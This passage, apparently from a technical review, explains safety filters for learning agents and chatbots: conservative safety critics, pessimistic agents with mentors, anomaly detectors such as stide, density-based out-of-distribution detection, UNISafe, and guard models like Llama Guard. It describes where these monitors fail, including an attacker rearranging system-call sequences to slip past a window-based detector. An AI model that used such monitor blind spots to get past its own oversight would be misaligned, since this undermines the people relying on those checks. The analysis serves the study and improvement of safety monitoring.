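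A trained critic estimates the danger of a state it has not seen by generalising from the states in its data. Robots normally encounter such unseen states. The conservative term affects the critic's estimates there only indirectly, through the estimates it shifted in other states.

### Resampling until an action passes

During exploration, the policy proposes an action at random according to its probabilities. If the critic's estimate is at or below a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise the policy proposes another. The threshold is

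(1 − *γ*) × (*χ* − failure rate in the previous round of training),

where *γ* is the discount of 0.99 and *χ* is the tolerated failure rate per episode. With *χ* = 0.03 and no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.0003. If more than 3% of the previous episodes ended in failure, the threshold is negative, and no action with an estimate of zero or more can pass.

If none of 100 proposed actions passes, the agent executes the one with the lowest estimated danger, however high that estimate is, because it has to do something. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that without the limit of 100 proposals, a critic that overestimates too much could stop the agent altogether. This default is still stricter than safe padding, which, in tests by Waga and colleagues, let the agent explore freely when no action passed.

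The paper describes the rule in two ways. According to the main text, the agent in practice draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger, whether or not it meets the threshold, so the threshold would never affect the choice. An appendix gives 100 as the maximum number of draws, which suggests that sampling stops at the first action that meets the threshold.

When the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated danger, only the order of the estimates matters, so adding the same amount to all of them would not change its choice. The conservative term does change the order. It moves actions towards the dangerous end of the ranking if they are more likely under the policy than in the data.

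This can make a false block persist. If the critic rejects an action, the action stops entering the data, so *d* falls. As long as the policy keeps proposing the action, *π*/*d* grows and so does the estimated danger. The safe step south from tile 4 of the ledge stayed blocked for a similar reason. Policy training counteracts the growth in *π*/*d* because it also uses the critic and makes the policy propose actions it rates as dangerous less often.

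### What the failure bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability, the chance of failure in an episode is at most

*χ* + *ζ* − Δ/(1 − *γ*) + √(2*δ*) × *γ* × *ε*/(1 − *γ*)².

Here *ζ* is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and *δ* limits how much one update may change the policy. The last quantity, *ε*, is the largest change in danger, in any state, from replacing the old policy's next action with the new policy's.

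With the values from the experiments, *γ* = 0.99 and *δ* = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 × *ε*. The proof uses the only general limit on *ε*, which is 2, so the term could be as high as 2,800, even though the theorem bounds a probability. Cancelling a term that large would require an average overestimate Δ above 28, but the critic caps its estimates at 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for these experiments unless *ε* was far below 2.

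The proof also assumes that the agent executes only actions that pass the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 100 proposals violates this assumption early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. In another theorem, they let the tolerated failure rate shrink as training proceeds. The bound on total failures then grows with the square root of the amount of data, so 100 times as much data raises it tenfold.

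### Five simulated robots

The experiments covered five tasks, with episodes of 500 steps:

| Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze with traps | 25 steps spent inside traps |
| Steer a car through a similar maze | 25 steps spent inside traps |
| Push an upright block with a robot arm | The block topples |
| Push a block inside a marked area | The block's centre leaves the area |
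| Walk with a four-legged robot | The robot falls |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, both with and without a penalty of 10 for each failure, and with two earlier safety methods. The first, constrained policy optimization (CPO), limits expected failures when it updates the policy but does not filter individual actions. The second used 20 critics and treated their disagreement as uncertainty.

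The paper plots the failure rates for each task and reports that they were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe exploration methods. Task rewards were comparable to or better than those of every other method. CPO and the 20 critics also eventually reached nearly zero failures per episode, but the conservative critic got there much earlier. A lower tolerated failure rate reduced failures further but slowed learning. Even with *χ* = 0, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic had not yet learned to recognise failure.

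It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the conservative term. The experiments used *α* = 0.5, and values of 0.05 and 5 gave nearly the same performance. According to the formula for a table, if the policy picks an action three times as often as it appears in the data, the action's estimated danger rises by 0.1 with the smallest *α* and reaches the cap with either of the others. Performance may have changed so little because the policy and the data rarely disagreed much, or because other parts of the method, such as the resampling, produced most of the improvement.

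### A critic trained where failure is acceptable

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic without the conservative term. Its method, SQRL, first trains the policy and the critic on an easier task where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator. The critic then filters actions while the agent learns a harder task.

The safety proof for SQRL makes four assumptions:

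- The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- The first task's data cover every state and action that occurs in the second.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

The second assumption excludes unseen situations. The last one excludes small risks. With the usual threshold of 0.1, for example, it doesn't allow any action to have a 2% chance of causing a fall. Srinivasan and colleagues use these assumptions in their analysis but not in their experiments, and they leave inputs outside the training data to future work.

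SQRL's discount adds another bias. At the default of 0.7 per step, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.7⁶, or 0.12, and the critic blocks the action that leads to it. If the failure is seven steps away, the score is 0.08 and the critic allows the action. Even an exact critic would therefore permit some actions after which failure is inevitable, if the failure is far enough away.

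In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after training at 0.3. It fell in about 5% of cases with SQRL and about three times as often without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the agent fell about 1% of the time. In a third task, a simulated hand had to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but turned it less successfully than an unfiltered policy did. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filtered policy as overly cautious on this task.

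Srinivasan and colleagues also found that early critics rated most actions as likely to fail. One reason is that the training data include the reckless behaviour of early policies. If a careful step came before a reckless one that caused a fall, the critic may learn to rate the careful step as dangerous too. The filter then rejects safe actions that the agent needs in order to learn the task. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the critic mostly on recent behaviour that it has already filtered.

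Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, used a moving particle and a simple car, for which the truly safe states are known, to compare the two ways of training a critic. They measured how reliably each critic rated safe states as safer than unsafe ones, and the conservative critic consistently did worse than SQRL's. The data came from random actions, while the critics had to evaluate an ideal safety controller. Random data rarely contain that controller's actions, so the conservative term raises the estimated danger of those actions, which may explain the result.

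A third critic separated the states almost perfectly. It learned the kind of look-ahead value that latent safety filters use. Unlike the other two critics, which learned only from failures, it also received the distance to danger.

### Why a critic may rate danger too low

Other critics underestimate danger. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost estimates of two standard methods, where cost counts safety violations, with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated the true cost. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) also name errors in cost estimates as a cause of safety violations.

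Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk favours actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.2, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.15 on average. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate is almost certainly 0.1, half the true risk. A monitor that executes whichever of 100 proposals it rates least risky has the same problem.

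Adding a constant to the cost did not solve the problem. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, and both reduced task performance. Their method stores recent unsafe states and adds cost to states that resemble them. The ten nearest unsafe states determine the added cost, and similarity falls to one half at a distance of about 0.03 between compressed states. The method greatly reduced violations in tests on eight simulated tasks. But because the added cost depends on similarity to stored states, a new danger unlike any of them gets almost no added cost.

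*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the highest estimate, so the shield becomes stricter where the critics disagree. This is closer to a general caution about unfamiliar situations, but it helps only if the critics disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and four networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

Preventing failures can make a critic less cautious, because the newest data then contain mostly safe cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a critic trained on such data can forget earlier kinds of failure. Its method stores safe and unsafe examples separately so that training always includes both. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports a related error in agents that learn to reach goals. When a failure ends the episode,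 standard training ignores the future the agent has lost, so the critic overestimates the agent's prospects.

Better labels may not be enough either. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tested a safety value learned from complete cost records on tasks with a cost budget of 25. Judging single steps by this value still exceeded the budget on three tasks, with costs of 31.5, 39.5 and 49.6. By contrast, *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that many critics do not estimate the actual probability of staying safe, and that methods relying on a poorly calibrated measure often become too cautious.

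### Acting on the worst plausible world model

The conservative critic makes a single estimate of danger and biases it upward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that keeps many world models and plans for the worst plausible one. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it from observations. It then selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold *β*. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

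Suppose the agent has three models and two policies:

| | Model 1 (probability 0.6) | Model 2 (probability 0.3) | Model 3 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the bold policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward of the careful policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With *β* = 0.8, the agent needs only the first two models. The worst case is 0.8 for the bold policy and 0.5 for the careful one, so the agent acts boldly. With *β* = 0.95, it must include the third model, which lowers the bold policy's worst case to 0, so the agent acts carefully. The unanimity rule is stricter still, since even the least probable rule that fits the data can cause a block.

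Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's expected reward in that draw exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. The agent considers both the true world model and an otherwise identical copy in which all reward stops forever once the valve opens. While the valve stays closed, both models predict the same observations, so no data can lower the copy's probability relative to the true model. If *β* is high enough to include the copy, the worst-case value of opening the valve is zero. The agent then does something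 else or lets the mentor decide.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − *β*)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true model and *c* is the copy's prior probability divided by *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires *β* to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can help, because the true model then starts with a higher probability.

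The main advantage over a critic that learns from failures is that nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. But the agent avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones. If the task requires opening the valve, the mentor has to open it first, and after that the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will leave it closed. The theorem also holds only if the class of models the agent considers includes both the true model and the copy.

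With probability 1, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. The computation is also intractable except for very simple classes of models, so practical systems could only approximate the agent.

### Asking for help far from known cases

Plaut and colleagues' learner stores the situations in which it asked the mentor and what the mentor did. When its current policy proposes an action, it finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if that situation is too far from the present one. It does not plan over world models. Unlike the conservative critic's caution, its caution depends directly on the distance to known cases.

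Here *L* limits how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one step can drop per unit of distance. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. The learner does not need to be given *L*, but it must be given a class of policies that contains the mentor's.

The impossibility proof shows why local generalization is not enough without a sufficiently simple policy class. Suppose situations range from 0 to 1 and are divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. With *L* = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of only 0.0025% on average. If the learner faces a million situations and asks the mentor 1,000 times, it has no information about at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses there, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions and has a chance of roughly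 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe throughout, whereas the mentor would never have caused one.

With a simple enough class, the added risk and the share of steps with a request for help shrink at rates that depend on *n*, the number of quantities that describe a situation. Over *T* steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the added risk shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on the number of requests grows like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For a million steps and one quantity, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000. For ten quantities, they equal 0.52 and about 720,000, so the learner might still need help in most steps.

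The guarantee compares the learner with its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. The mentor must also be available whenever the learner asks. The distance measure has to reflect what matters for safety. For example, a learner whose only input is speed can't detect a wet floor, so it would not ask for help there.

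## Anomaly detectors that block what looks unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' learner asks for help when a situation is far from every stored case. An anomaly detector applies a similar test, but it usually blocks the situation or raises an alarm. It learns only from normal examples, which is called one-class detection, and treats anything that differs enough from them as unsafe. This suits engineers who have plenty of normal data but few examples of the failures they want to prevent.

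Because the detector never learns what danger looks like, its verdicts depend entirely on how it measures familiarity.

### Recording a program's normal behaviour

Programs open files, read data and start other programs by sending the operating system requests called system calls. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed recording the order of these calls while a program runs normally, and treating orders missing from the record as a possible sign of attack. The idea came from the immune system, which has to tell the body's own material from foreign material.

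The researchers' main test case was sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 messages covering as many normal uses as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. Almost no new patterns of calls appeared after the first 3,000 or so, so sendmail's normal behaviour was regular enough that a new pattern could indicate something abnormal.

A new pattern did not always mean an attack. Forrest and colleagues tested a forwarding loop, a configuration mistake that makes two accounts send the same message back and forth. With a window of six calls, 1.8% of the loop's patterns were missing from the record, compared with only 0.3% for one successful attack that let an outsider modify files by email. An alarm threshold between the two would have caught the mistake and missed the attack. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss attacks that leave the order of calls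 unchanged, such as stealing a file just before a program restricts access to it.

The original record stored pairs of calls and the distance between them. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) switched to exact sequences in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. They slid a fixed-length window along the normal traces and stored each sequence in a database. The detector, now known as stide, compares each window of a new trace with this database and counts a mismatch if there is no identical entry.

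Hofmeyr and colleagues deliberately left some legitimate behaviour out of the database. For example, a program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code it almost never uses. Its designers intended that behaviour, but an administrator would probably still want to know about it. This choice is reasonable for a monitor that only raises alarms, but a monitor that blocked the program would stop the error handling just when the program needed it.

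### The window limit

Suppose the normal traces are a-b-c-d and x-b-c-y, where each letter stands for a system call, and a new trace reads a-b-c-y.

| Window length | Sequences in the database | Windows in the new trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ab, bc, cd, xb, cy | ab, bc, cy | pass |
| 3 | abc, bcd, xbc, bcy | abc, bcy | pass |
| 4 | abcd, xbcy | abcy | flag |

Every part of the new trace is normal, and only the combination of a at the start and y at the end is new. With a window of 3, stide checks each call against only the two calls before it, so after b-c it accepts both d and y, whether the trace began with a or x. This is a form of state merging, since all histories that end in the same two calls are treated the same. A window of 4 distinguishes the two histories.

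In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) call a sequence like a-b-c-y a minimal foreign sequence, meaning that it never occurs in the normal data but all of its shorter parts do. Stide can flag a trace only if its window is at least as long as the shortest minimal foreign sequence in that trace, because any window missing from the database must contain such a sequence.

To confirm this limit, Tan and Maxion generated a million training symbols and inserted foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 into test data. They tried every window length from 2 to 15. Stide found every foreign sequence that fit within its window and missed every longer one. A second detector, which estimated the probability of each symbol from the ones before it, found all of them at every window length. The foreign sequences were made of rare pieces, each making up at most 0.5% of the training data. A detector that uses probabilities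 can react to such pieces, while stide checks only whether a sequence occurred in training.

The paper's title refers to a puzzle from the original experiments, in which stide needed a window of at least six to detect every attack. Tan and Maxion traced this number to a single recording, whose only minimal foreign sequence was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. In each of the other ten sendmail recordings they list, the shortest such sequence was two calls long, so a window of two would have been enough without it. They add that nobody had established whether the six-call sequence came from the attack. It may have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data.

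Engineers cannot find the right window length from normal data, because normal data contain no foreign sequences. They would need examples of the attacks, which one-class detection is supposed to work without. An attacker who knows the window length may also be able to rearrange an attack so that its foreign sequences are all too long to detect. Tan and Maxion report preliminary signs that this works.

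### What a longer window costs

Data in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) contradict Tan and Maxion's claim that solving the problem with a very long window would need more computing power but would not affect accuracy. Inoue and Somayaji trained detectors on 21 days of normal activity from named, a program that looks up internet addresses, and counted false alarms over the next 12 days. They tested both exact windows and the older record of pairs, known as lookahead pairs.

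| Window length | False alarms per day, exact windows | False alarms per day, lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 135.35 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 1,534.08 | 7.11 |

A longer window can only add mismatches. If a short sequence is missing from the database, every longer window that contains it is missing too. Familiar short sequences can also join into long ones that have never occurred, and the number of possible combinations grows too quickly with length for any realistic amount of training data to cover them all.

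Part of the increase comes from counting the same novelty several times. A new sequence of three calls falls inside up to eight windows of length 10, so the four false alarms at length 3 can account for at most 32 of the 400 at length 10. Most of the 400 therefore came from new combinations of familiar parts. The attack a-b-c-y is also such a combination, and stide cannot distinguish it from a harmless one.

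Lookahead pairs raise fewer false alarms than exact windows because they treat a sequence as normal if each of its pairs has occurred at the same distance in normal traces. Suppose the normal traces are a-b-d, e-b-c and a-f-c. The trace a-b-c is new, so exact windows of length 3 flag it. A record of pairs accepts it, because b has followed a, c has followed b, and c has occurred two places after a. For the `named` data at length 6, the exact database accepts 958 sequences and the pairs accept about 9.4 million. Inoue and Somayaji acknowledge that accepting more sequences makes the pairs less sensitive to some attacks and gives attackers more ways to imitate normal behaviour.

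### Density models that prefer foreign images

Stide can look for exact matches because programs repeat themselves. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an image detector needs a graded measure of familiarity. One option is a density model, which learns from training images to assign a probability density to any image. The obvious rule is to flag images with low density.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this rule can fail badly. They trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher densities than the animals and vehicles, so a detector that flags low densities would have treated the house numbers as more normal than the kind of images it was trained on. Models trained on house numbers, however, correctly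 gave lower densities to animals and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained this partly by the statistics of the two sets. The house numbers have similar average pixel values but vary less around them, so they lie near the centre of the region that the training images occupy. A simple calculation shows why that raises their density. Suppose an image consists of 100 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its density is

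−½ × (sum of the squared numbers).

For a typical training image the sum is about 100, which gives −50. For a foreign image whose numbers vary half as much, the sum is about 25, which gives −12.5. The foreign image therefore has a density e<sup>37.5</sup> times as high, although the training source would almost never produce an image like it. This happens because density is highest at the centre, but in 100 dimensions nearly all the data lie some distance from it.

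A detector can account for this by flagging images whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. It will still pass an unfamiliar image whose density is typical.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson gave an explanation based on inductive bias in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They found that normalizing flows, a common type of density model, mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is similar in almost all images, whatever their content. Detection improved when they changed the network's design so that it had to rely more on content.

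### Detectors built on a classifier

The general problem of detecting inputs from a different source than the training data is called out-of-distribution detection. Many methods reuse a classifier built for another purpose instead of using a density model. In 2025, Li and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure something other than unfamiliarity.

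Their example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs. One family of methods flags an input if the classifier is unsure of its class. But a picture of an airplane may contain features that the classifier strongly associates with one of the two animals, so the classifier is confident and the detector lets the picture through. A blurry photograph of a cat may leave the classifier unsure, so the detector flags it even though cats are a familiar class.

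Another family of detectors compares the classifier's internal features for an input with those for the training images, and flags the input if they are far apart. The classifier learned these features to separate cats from dogs, which did not require keeping the information that distinguishes airplanes from both. The planner's latent representation in the maze had a similar defect, since its training did little to make it keep information about the obstacle.

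Li and colleagues conclude that there is no simple fix, because larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on sample outliers all leave the classifier with the same mismatched objective. They also find that density models have their own fundamental limitations. Work on robots in 2025 and 2026 has tested the narrower question of whether a model can predict the result of one particular action.

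### How UNISafe scores disagreement

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, a robot filter that treats an action as hazardous if the robot's world model cannot reliably predict the action's outcome. The filter scores the current latent and the action together, because the predicted latent alone can be misleading. In one example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone that is missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump out of the zone to a safe place. The predicted latent looks familiar, so a detector that checks only that latent would permit the action.

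To get a score, Seo and colleagues train between five and ten small networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next latent as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The score is

(entropy of the averaged prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions),

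where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect. If they agree that a block may fall either way, each prediction is broad, but so is their average, and the difference is close to zero.

For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread *s* and means a distance Δ apart, the paper's formula reduces to

ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ² / (4*s*²))).

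The score is 0 when the means coincide, 0.12 when they are one spread apart, 0.38 at two spreads, and 0.67 at four, close to the maximum of 0.69. The same distance between means therefore gives a higher score when both networks are confident.

### A threshold set on familiar data

UNISafe has no unfamiliar examples to calibrate on, so Seo and colleagues applied conformal calibration to familiar ones. For a task in which a robot arm pulls a block from a stack, they used 100 held-out runs. They took the 95th percentile of the scores within each run and set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these 100 values. This gives at least a 95% probability that a new run from the same source has at most 5% of its transitions above the threshold.

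UNISafe's calibration limits how often the detector flags familiar behaviour. It doesn't limit how many hazards the detector misses, whereas the maze filters were calibrated on hazards to limit false permits. UNISafe's calibration also doesn't limit false blocks of safe but unfamiliar actions.

The filter also has to act before the robot reaches an unpredictable situation. Other latent safety filters plan ahead with a margin that is negative for known failures. UNISafe uses the smaller of that margin and

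*κ* × (threshold − disagreement score),

where *κ* is a positive constant. The combined margin is also negative for transitions with a score above the threshold, so the look-ahead value covers these as well as known failures. If the planned action has too high a score or leads to a latent with too low a value, the filter substitutes the action it considers safest.

When the substitute action is itself unpredictable, Seo and colleagues propose halting the robot and calling a person. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, changing the target block's colour left the score below the threshold, and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot halted.

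### Simulation results for both errors

In one test, a simulated car moved at constant speed and could only steer. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, so the detector had to infer the danger zone from the absence of data. Seo and colleagues compared each filter's outputs with the exact solution, which they could compute for this simple car. They also recorded how many drives stayed safe when each filter was in control.

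| Measure of familiarity | False-permit rate | False-block rate | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |
| Density of the latent and action together | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 higher | 56.1% | 1.3% | not reported |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 lower | 3.3% | 14.8% | not reported |

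The density model that used only the latent as input permitted almost half of the unsafe cases, which fits the example of the car that jumps to safety in the model's predictions. Adding the action as an input removed most of these errors. The threshold mattered about as much as the choice of measure, since raising it by 0.3 made disagreement the worst detector in the table.

Treating unfamiliar transitions as hazards helps mainly when examples of failure are scarce. In another car test, Seo and colleagues added random drives, some of which hit an obstacle, to 1,000 careful ones. With no random drives, a filter that treated only labelled failures as hazards averaged 50% accuracy over safe and unsafe cases, no better than guessing, while UNISafe averaged 84%. With 50 random drives, the first filter averaged 84% and UNISafe 93%. With 500, both reached 97%.

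In the harder block task, the arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% |
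| UNISafe with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter trained on successes, a pure one-class detector, prevented only about a third of the failures. UNISafe prevented more by combining labelled failures with the disagreement score, but it also overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that used only labelled failures. Seo and colleagues do not report how many of the overridden actions were safe, so the timed-out runs are the best indication of false blocks.

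Some other setups ran out of time much more often. A version that measured only how far the networks' mean predictions differed, without separating ignorance from randomness, cut failures to 18% but ran out of time in 28% of runs. When UNISafe filtered a different controller, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, it cut failures from 44% of runs to 15% but raised timeouts from 4% to 28%.

Seo and colleagues also tested two training methods with a conservative term similar to the safety critic's. The arm failed in 33% of runs with one and 41% with the other, so neither did better than the filter that accounted only for labelled failures.

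UNISafe was tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the filter that accounted only for labelled failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. Because the test used only sequences that had ended in failure, it does not show how often UNISafe blocks safe actions. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks with UNISafe running.

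### When imagined futures look familiar again

UNISafe learns its look-ahead value from futures its world model imagines, up to 30 steps long in the block task. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement stays informative over such imagined runs. They used the same type of world model as UNISafe on four simulated movement tasks and measured disagreement with a similar score from five networks. They let the model imagine 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, then executed the same actions in the simulator.

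When imagined runs started from unfamiliar states, the networks disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar states. Meanwhile, the gap between the imagined and actual body positions kept growing. The model seemed to pull its imagined runs back toward situations common in training, where the networks agree. It also overestimated rewards, probably because those situations tended to be successful.

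The effect on UNISafe depends on when the disagreement appears. UNISafe's look-ahead value keeps the worst margin along an imagined path, so one score above the threshold marks the path as unsafe even if later scores are low. But if the error builds up while every score stays below the threshold, the filter does not detect it. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. They suspect that the world model's inductive bias is the cause and that a better uncertainty score alone would not fix the problem.

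### Measuring the error instead of the unfamiliarity

*When World Models Lie* demonstrates a related failure in UNISafe. A simulated car crosses a slippery area that makes it move 1.5 times as fast as it ever did in training. Neither the images nor the steering commands are unusual, so the networks make similar predictions, all of them wrong. The disagreement score stays below its threshold until the car hits an obstacle. Across the whole map, scores are about the same inside the slippery area as outside it.

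Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's recent prediction errors. At each step, they compare the latent the model predicted with the latent the encoder computes from the new image. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent. The filter then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on it. An unfamiliar situation therefore makes the filter little more cautious if the model predicts it well.

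The radius adapts by a feedback rule similar to the one that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning. It is a percentile of past errors, initially the 80th. After each step,

new *α* = old *α* + 0.05 × (0.2 − *m*),

where *m* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the percentile is 100 × (1 − *α*). An error outside the radius moves the percentile from 80 to 84. Each error inside it moves the percentile down by 1, so four accurate predictions cancel one miss. A fixed cap, calibrated on held-out runs, keeps the search from including latents too far from the prediction. The filter starts at the cap because it has no errors to learn from yet.

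On the slippery car, the error rose as soon as the car entered the area. The radius grew, the worst-case value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The theorem behind the method limits how often the error exceeds the radius. For the settings in the simulated arm experiment, the limit over *T* steps is

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/*T*,

with a probability of at least 95%. Over 100 steps, that still allows errors outside the radius at 47% of steps. Cao and Bansal state that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

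Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then disturbed the model by delaying its images or changing the time between its steps. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its score repeatedly crossed the threshold, which often stalled the arm before it could finish. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, but it left more runs unfinished than under ordinary conditions, partly because the arm's controller had never learned to resume after an intervention.

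In their hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws with four filters, for 480 runs in total. When the arm jerked the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, since the jerk was unfamiliar as well as hard to predict. When the filters received images that were ten steps old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. Old images still look like training images, which may be why UNISafe's score barely changed.

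The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. The filter's main weakness is that it adapts only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the slippery area began right in front of the obstacle, the first large error might come too late for the car to turn.

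## Guard models that classify prompts and responses

A guard model is usually a language model that reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's response and labels it safe or unsafe. The chatbot's operator blocks whatever the model labels unsafe. Unlike an anomaly detector, which learns only from normal examples, a guard model also learns from chatbot developers' large collections of harmful messages. Widely used guards include Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and WildGuard from the research institute Allen AI.

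A guard model labels every message, even on topics absent from its training examples. It has no separate default rule for unfamiliar messages, so the label depends on which one its training favours for them. The probability the model assigns to the label is often the operator's only hint that it is a guess.

### From a message to a verdict

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue a text. A guard receives the message, usually with a description of what counts as unsafe, and has to continue with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". If *s* and *u* are the scores of these two words, the probability of harm is

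*p* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u* − *s*))).

The probability *p* depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Guards normally output the likelier label, which means blocking a message if *p* is above 0.5.

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a false block costs *C*<sub>block</sub>, a false permit costs *C*<sub>permit</sub>, and correct verdicts cost nothing. If a message is harmful with probability *p*, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>block</sub> on average, and permitting it costs *p* × *C*<sub>permit</sub>. Blocking is cheaper if

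(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>block</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>permit</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>block</sub> / (*C*<sub>block</sub> + *C*<sub>permit</sub>).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct verdicts can also carry losses. If a false permit is 19 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the guard should block a message that is 94% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

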